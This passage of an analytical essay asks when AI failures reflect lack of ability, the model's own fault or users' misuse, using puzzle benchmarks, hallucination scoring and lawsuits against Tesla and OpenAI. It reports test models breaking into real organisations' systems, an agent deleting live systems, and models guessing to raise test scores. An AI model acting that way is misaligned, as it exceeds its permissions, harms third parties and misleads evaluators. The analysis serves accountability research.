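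The objection that the models lacked room to write out their answers fails for most of the results. Lawsen himself estimates that each move takes about 10 tokens, the pieces of words that models read and write, so the full solution for 8 disks would take about 2,550. The models had up to 64,000, and he admits that most of them failed well before reaching that limit. Shojaee and colleagues add that with 8 disks the first wrong move came at around move 40. Stopping early would leave the list of moves unfinished, but it wouldn't explain a wrong move near the beginning. Shojaee and colleagues dropped puzzles with more than 12 disks, where the limit could matter.

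Lawsen was right about a different puzzle, in which pairs of people cross a river in a small boat. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) confirms that some versions had no solution, because a three-person boat can take at most five pairs across under the rules. Shojaee and colleagues had scored the models as failing with six or more pairs. They have since removed those versions, but point out that the models mostly failed with three or more pairs, though three pairs need only 11 crossings.

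The program is also evidence of ability, but knowing how to solve the puzzle is a different ability from making 255 moves without a mistake. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the standard solution was in the models' training data, in which case a model could write the program from memory. Even a perfect understanding of the method wouldn't prove that a model can carry out every move, just as a coach's knowledge of archery doesn't prove that she can hit the target.

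Researchers still disagree about why the models failed at the moves. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) attributes this to small random errors that add up, rather than to a failure of reasoning. The paper reports a test in which models had to give the first moves of a 10-disk puzzle with randomly relabelled disks, and the same collapse occurred when they were asked for more moves. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) also mentions compounding errors, but adds that a model fails sharply once a puzzle needs more steps than the model can track.

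If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, it should complete the 31 moves for 5 disks without error in about 97% of attempts, and the 255 moves for 8 disks in about 77%. One model that Apple tested was nearly perfect with 5 disks, so a constant rate of random slips would not explain its collapse at 8. Its error rate must have risen with the size of the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues also ran one model without the usual randomness in its choice of words, and it still collapsed, slightly earlier than it had with randomness. The 2026 test kept the number of disks at 10, so its result is compatible with slips that become more common in larger puzzles.

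If slips caused the failures, the models resemble a clerk who can multiply but can't be relied on to get through a column of a thousand figures without a mistake. If the models lost track of the disks, they had a limitation. Neither explanation implies misuse, which would require that the models could have avoided the errors by using the same ability differently. Spare room and a ready-made procedure did not enable them to do so. However, these models date from early 2025, and their failures are little evidence of what later ones can do.

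### When a guess costs nothing

Language models sometimes state falsehoods fluently when they could have said "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Kalai and colleagues, traces this to how models are trained and tested. Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model that has not seen them often enough cannot work them out. This limitation explains ignorance but not error, as Kant said of human limits. The paper explains why the model gives a date anyway by looking at how people grade its answers.

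Many well-known tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess therefore never scores worse than abstaining, and on average it scores better if it has any chance of being right. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of a test's 100 questions and has a 30% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it guesses, it can expect 60 + 12 = 72 points and 28 false answers. If it abstains when it doesn't know, it gets 60 points and gives no false answers. Developers who select models by their scores will prefer the one that guesses.

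Kalai and colleagues propose that the test should state a confidence level *t* and take off *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*).

This is greater than zero, the score for abstaining, only when *p* is greater than *t*. For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25, or 3 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right can expect 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points if it answers. With a 70% chance, it can expect 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so it should abstain. In the test with 100 questions, the model that guesses would now get 60 + 12 − 84 = −12 points, and the one that abstains would still get 60.

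The proposal resembles Descartes's rule of right use, since both recommend withholding an answer unless one is sure enough. As the threshold *t* approaches 1, the penalty grows without limit and only certainty justifies an answer, which is Descartes's standard. A threshold of 0.75 is closer to Locke's. Both rules also require the ability to tell how sure one should be. If a model is as confident of its bad guesses as of its good answers, it can't learn from a penalty which ones to withhold. Gassendi raised the same problem about clear perception.

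The comparison does not extend to fault. Descartes blamed the person who judges because she could have withheld judgment and did not. A model that guesses is doing what its training favoured. In Millikan's terms, a habit of guessing that spread because it raised scores performs its function when it produces a guess, just as a male hoverfly's chasing reflex does when he chases a pebble. A student whose teachers have drilled her to fill in every box is in a similar position at first, but she can notice the habit and practise a better one. The developer chooses the model's training, so we can't fault the model for not training itself differently.

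A model may still guess in some cases where it was able to abstain. If a tester states the penalty for wrong answers in the prompt and the model then abstains on the right questions, it could already distinguish doubtful answers from reliable ones, but the usual instructions gave it no reason to use that ability. Its guesses under those instructions would then be failures of performance. Whether they are also misuse depends on whether a model can be at fault, which these experiments can't settle.

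### When a failure deserves an excuse

Millière and Rathkopf are right that a system can fail a test despite having the ability being tested. But a developer can misuse their argument to excuse every failure, because there is always another prompt, another harness or a longer time limit to try.

Like the dowser, the developer should have to name the better conditions in advance and then test the model on new problems. If the developer can choose the conditions afterwards, much of the apparent success will be due to chance. Suppose a model has a one in ten chance of guessing the right answer to a question. If the developer tries twenty set-ups and the guesses are independent, the chance of at least one right answer is about 88%. A report that mentions only the successful set-up would look like evidence of a hidden ability.

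The new conditions also must not supply what the model lacked. ARC Prize ran Astra in a third harness, where it could write and run its own programs, including one that solved mazes. ARC Prize described those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. Keeping a model's own reasoning adds no information about the games, so the Provider Adapter result is stronger evidence about the model itself. It also helps to test a weaker system with the same advantage. GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% with similar settings, though on a different set of games, which suggests that memory alone is not enough to win the games.

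Evidence from inside the model can help when it shows what the model uses to produce its answers. Millière and Rathkopf warn that researchers can find patterns in a network that contribute little to its behavior. In a better experiment, researchers would disable the supposed mechanism to see whether the model's successes disappear, then remove the supposed interference to see whether its failures disappear. If both happened, we would have the kind of common structure that Smith required behind a person's right answers.

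Without such evidence, repeated failure should count as a lack of ability for the time being, but only if the tester has given the model enough time, a clear question and the settings its developer recommends. A later success may overturn that judgment, as it did for Sol's score. But accepting an excuse for a failure also limits what can be claimed about the model's ability. Anyone who explains Astra's lower score by its missing memory can claim only that Astra can master the games when it keeps its reasoning. A customer whose software discards that reasoning should expect something closer to 62.7%.

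## When an AI system's error is blamed on the people who use it

When a customer runs an AI model with the wrong settings and gets a wrong answer, the company may say the mistake was his. That can be true, just as the manager who printed the clerk's rough estimate on an invoice had misused it. But the company has an interest in blaming the customer, because a user's mistake usually costs it less than a defect in the product. Accident researchers met this kind of explanation long before chatbots, mostly in aviation, and learned to distrust it.

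### Why accident researchers distrust "human error"

During the Second World War, American bomber pilots kept retracting their wheels just after landing, when they meant to raise the flaps. The air force called this pilot error. The psychologist Alphonse Chapanis found that the cockpits had two identical switches side by side, one for the wheels and one for the flaps. Pilots of a transport plane with a different layout rarely made the mistake. Chapanis fixed a small rubber wheel to the wheel control and a wedge to the flap control, and the pilots stopped confusing them.

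The bomber pilots' errors count as misuse under the counterfactual test, because the pilots had good eyes and hands and each could have reached for the other switch. Yet a reprimand would have changed one pilot at most, while the rubber wheel helped everyone who flew the plane.

The British psychologist James Reason built a general theory on cases like this in *Human Error* (1990) and later work. He called the slips of people in direct contact with a system, such as pilots and nurses, active failures. He looked behind these for latent conditions, which are weaknesses that designers, managers and procedure writers leave in a system, such as too few staff or an alarm that goes off so often that people ignore it. A latent condition can go unnoticed for years until it combines with a slip. The manager's invoice forms, which had no second box for the total, are a small example.

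The safety researchers David Woods and Sidney Dekker, writing with three colleagues, go further in *Behind Human Error*. They think "human error" is a label people attach afterwards, when they know how things turned out. An investigator who knows that 368 is wrong can see at once which figure the clerk should have rechecked, but the clerk had forty invoices and nothing set that one apart. Dekker advises investigators to find out why the action made sense to the person at the time, and to treat the discovery of an error as the start of the inquiry.

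This is good advice for preventing the next accident, but it is less helpful for deciding who is to blame. Designers and managers also had deadlines and distractions. If circumstances excuse the pilot, they may also excuse whoever put the switches side by side, and then nobody is at fault. An investigator can keep looking for causes after she finds a slip and still conclude that a pilot who flew drunk should not have flown.

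### The nearest human

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human operator of a highly automated system can absorb blame for its failures, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When the system fails, people hold the nearest person responsible, although she had little control over what the machine did, and the technology keeps its reputation. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in industry, adds in its account of her work that this can happen by accident or on purpose.

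The columnist John Naughton, in *This morning’s Observer column*, gives three examples of people blamed for a system's error: the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air France airliner, and the safety driver of an Uber test car. At Three Mile Island, in 1979, a valve stuck open. A light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it, and the operators took this to mean the valve was shut. Like the clerk with the smudged page, they reasoned sensibly from what was in front of them.

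The Uber driver is a harder case because she did misuse her attention. Her car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and investigators found that she had been watching a programme on her phone. But Uber had also asked her to sit alone in a car that drove itself well for hours and to stay ready for the moment when it didn't, which people do badly. She was therefore a moral crumple zone only insofar as she took blame that belonged to Uber. Elish's term describes misattributed blame, so anyone who applies it has to show that the blame was misattributed in that case.

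The anthropologist Veronica Barassi doubts that the error is in either the person or the machine. In *Toward a theory of AI errors* (2024), she argues that an AI failure is a social reality in which data, technology and society are intertwined, whereas computer scientists treat it as something they can predict and learn from. According to *Sociotechnical Errors* (2025), she holds that systems that promise humanlike knowledge repeat old patterns in how people come to know things.

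In a hypothetical case, a hospital buys a program that picks out patients who need extra care. Its designers measured need by the past cost of each patient's treatment, so the program rates a sick man who could never afford a doctor as healthy. The program calculates his score correctly and the nurse reads it correctly, but he goes home without extra care. The designers made the error when they treated spending as a measure of need.

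Barassi's approach works well here, and it would spare the nurse an unfair reprimand. It is less helpful for deciding what should happen next, because a failure that belongs to a whole society is hard to assign to anyone, even though in this case somebody chose the measure and could choose a better one.

Blaming the machine can also hide choices that people made. An essay on AIhub argues that the phrase "autonomous behavior" seems to explain a failure without identifying anyone responsible for it. When an AI agent deletes a company's live systems, people set its permissions, designed its training and authorised its deployment.

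### Misuse that a maker could foresee

Article 3(13) of the EU's AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. The intended purpose depends on the provider's advertising and sales material as well as the small print, so a company that sells a program as a doctor can't easily say that it meant the program only for amusement.

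Article 9 will require providers of high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants, to assess the risks of foreseeable misuse as well as of intended use. Providers must then remove or reduce those risks through design as far as is technically feasible. They must also take protective measures against the risks that remain, and give information and, where appropriate, training to the organisations that use the system. Chapanis would have approved of putting design first. If a provider knows that people will press the wrong switch and a design fix is technically feasible, a warning alone isn't enough.

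While the AI Act governs what makers do before anything goes wrong, Directive 2024/2853, the EU's new product liability law, determines who pays afterwards. It covers software, including AI, and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, the date by which member states must have written it into national law. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use, its presentation, any ability to go on learning, and the needs of its intended users. The directive's preamble adds that foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration or the behaviour of children.

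Under these rules, the same error can involve both misuse and defect, which Descartes treated as alternatives. A court can find that a saw without a guard is defective because carpenters' attention wanders, and also that the carpenter whose attention wandered used it badly.

### Benavides v. Tesla

In August 2025, an American jury ruled on a fatal crash involving Autopilot, a Tesla system that steers and controls speed while a driver supervises. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The car hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside it, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon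 Angulo.

Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, so only Tesla faced the jury. The jurors found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%, and *Benavides v. Tesla*, a CarComplaints report, puts the award at $242,570,000. Of this, $200 million was punitive damages and $42.57 million was Tesla's 33% share of about $129 million in compensation.

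Tesla (2025) asked the judge to overturn the verdict, arguing that McGee alone had caused the crash. He was speeding in the dark with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and he drove past a stop sign with one hand on the wheel and the other feeling for his phone. The plaintiffs had alleged that Autopilot was defective because McGee could use it on a road it was unsuited to, it checked his attention only through his hands on the wheel, and its automatic braking covered only obstacles in the car's own lane.

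Much of the charge of misuse against McGee is sound. Drivers have to watch the road and obey stop signs, so there was a standard of right use. He could have left the phone where it fell, and he admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention. The plaintiffs question whether the failure was entirely his own, arguing that he had a misleading idea of how safe Autopilot was (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). If he believed that the car would stop by itself, he was still careless, but he thought he was taking a smaller risk.

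The other condition is that Autopilot was good enough, which depends on what it is for. It was good enough if it is meant only to help a driver who is watching the road, but not if it is also meant to keep him watching, since it let McGee look for a phone at 62 miles an hour. The jury's percentages make sense on the second view. McGee misused the car, and the car did too little about a misuse that Tesla could foresee.

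Tesla's best argument is about causation. It says that no car sold in 2019 had all the features the plaintiffs' experts wanted, that none could have avoided a crash at that speed, and that the experts gave no evidence that different features would have changed McGee's behaviour. A camera might have noticed his wandering attention earlier and shut Autopilot off, but a man willing to look for a phone at that speed might have done so in an ordinary car too. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, held that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict. Tesla appealed, and in November it was still arguing that the driver's recklessness, not a defect, caused the collision (Curley 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

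It also matters who is suing. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the driver in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash had been drinking, and that jury found no fault in Tesla. Benavides and Angulo were bystanders who had misused nothing, so McGee's carelessness did not defeat their claim against Tesla, though it was a reason for him to pay too. The new European directive follows this reasoning. Where a defect and a third person's act together cause an injury, the manufacturer still owes the victim full compensation. A court may reduce this only for the victim's own fault, or that of someone she is responsible for. Under such a rule, Benavides's family and Angulo could have claimed the whole $129 million from Tesla, which would then have had to seek McGee's share from him.

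### Raine v. OpenAI

In the suit against OpenAI, by contrast, the person accused of misuse is the one who died. Adam Raine killed himself in April 2025, at sixteen. He had begun using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later talked to it about suicide. In their *First Amended Complaint*, his parents allege that it encouraged him and gave him instructions, and they accuse OpenAI of defective design and failure to warn.

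OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that, to the extent that anything caused it, the company blames Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". OpenAI points out that its terms forbid users to ask for advice about self-harm and tell them not to rely on ChatGPT as their only source of truth. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied in a statement that Adam had engaged with ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (quoted in Carrier Management, 2025).

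Lawyers plead every defence that might apply, so the defences don't have to be consistent with one another. Still, it is hard to see how asking an AI system for advice on self-harm could be both forbidden and unforeseeable, since a company that writes a rule against it has foreseen that people will do it.

OpenAI also said that Adam had had suicidal thoughts since he was eleven, and that he told ChatGPT he had asked people around him for help and been ignored. OpenAI argues in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the court needs this fuller picture. If these statements are accurate, they bear on what caused his death. They don't show that he misused ChatGPT, because someone can be ill for years before using a program and still use it just as its makers expect.

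The four conditions support a charge against the user less in this case than in the other two. One condition is that the system was good enough. In August 2025, OpenAI said that parts of ChatGPT's safety training could degrade in long conversations, according to Antena 3's *Replica șocantă dată de OpenAI în procesul împotriva ChatGPT*, which draws on The Guardian. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline when someone first mentioned suicide but, after many messages, give an answer that went against its safeguards. By OpenAI's own description, this is a fault in the product, and it appears in the kind of long exchange that the Raines describe.

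The terms of service set a standard of right use, but OpenAI wrote them. It is doubtful whether a suicidal sixteen-year-old boy could have used ChatGPT differently, or whether his failure to do so was his own in the relevant sense. Watson's comparison with normal self-control cannot support the charge against someone whose illness consists partly in losing that control. The transcripts could strengthen OpenAI's position on the first condition if they show that the safeguards worked and that Adam deliberately got round them, but they would do little to support the rest of the charge.

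The courts have been slow to reach these questions. In February 2026, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) joined the Raines' case with eleven other suits against OpenAI, which the company had supported and the Raines had opposed. The judge stayed all twelve until a trial judge could take them over. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI expected that to happen within days. The number of suits has kept growing, and in November 2026 Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* still included the Raines' suit among them.

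### When the user is the maker's own tester

The AI companies Anthropic and Meta both disclosed in 2026 that models under test had broken into the systems of real organisations, and both attributed this to misconfigured tests. In these cases the "user" worked for the developer or on its behalf. The explanation therefore moves the fault from the model to the people who set up the test but keeps it within the company, whereas OpenAI's defence moves it outside.

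The charge against the testers is plausible. Anyone who tests a model's ability to attack computers is supposed to keep it away from real ones, and a tester can check the settings before starting. It is less clear whether the failure was entirely a tester's own. If one wrong setting was enough to connect a model to the outside world, James Reason would look for the latent condition, such as a missing second barrier or a schedule that left no time for a check.

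The explanation doesn't consider whether the model the testers were using was sound. A wrong setting explains how a model could reach a real organisation, but not why it continued once it got there. A model might mistake a real network for a simulated one, the opposite of the mistake made by Sosa's pilot in the simulator. If the model had no sign that the network was real, the testers' error accounts for the whole event. If it had plain signs and carried on, its judgement was also at fault, and correcting the setting won't fix that.

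Researchers could distinguish the two possibilities by putting the same model in a sealed test, varying the signs that its target is real, and seeing whether it stops. A company that has only repaired its settings knows that the model can't get out the same way again, but doesn't yet know what the model would do if it could get out.

### No tool is safe under every use

Developers have a serious reply, which is that any useful tool can do harm in the wrong hands. A knife sharp enough to cut bread can also cut a finger. Tesla writes that "no car can be foolproof", and that any safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers while it protects countless others. It argues that if makers have to pay whenever someone overrides a safety feature, they will stop offering such features and more people will die. *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say* (Kang, 2026) reports that business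 groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce made a similar argument on appeal, warning that the verdict could stifle innovation.

The argument is strongest where a maker pays for the harm its product causes but gets nothing for the harm it prevents. Suppose a driving aid prevents 100 deaths a year and causes 10, because some drivers stop watching the road. The families of the 10 can sue, but nobody pays the company for preventing the other 100 deaths. A company that looks only at its legal bills might therefore withdraw the aid, even though 90 more people would die each year without it.

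But the plaintiffs in these cases asked for a better version of Autopilot, not for its withdrawal or for a product that was safe under every use. Suppose a camera that checks where drivers are looking would prevent 8 of the 10 deaths without reducing the aid's other benefits. The aid would then save 98 lives on balance instead of 90. The developers compare the 90 with zero, but the complaint is that it could have been 98. *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* (Curley, 2026) reports that an association of plaintiffs' lawyers told the appeal court that liability gives companies a reason to make such improvements. The lawyers have an interest in saying so, but the incentive is real as long as the improvement costs less than the damages.

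This reply works only with evidence that the better version was possible at the time and would have made a difference, which Tesla disputes about McGee. It also covers only misuse that a maker could reasonably foresee. For a car that steers itself, the list of such misuses is fairly short, with inattention at the top. People use chatbots for almost anything, and a developer can't prepare for every use. It can fairly say that some uses surprised it, but it can't say so about a kind of conversation that it had already trained the system to handle and written a rule to forbid.
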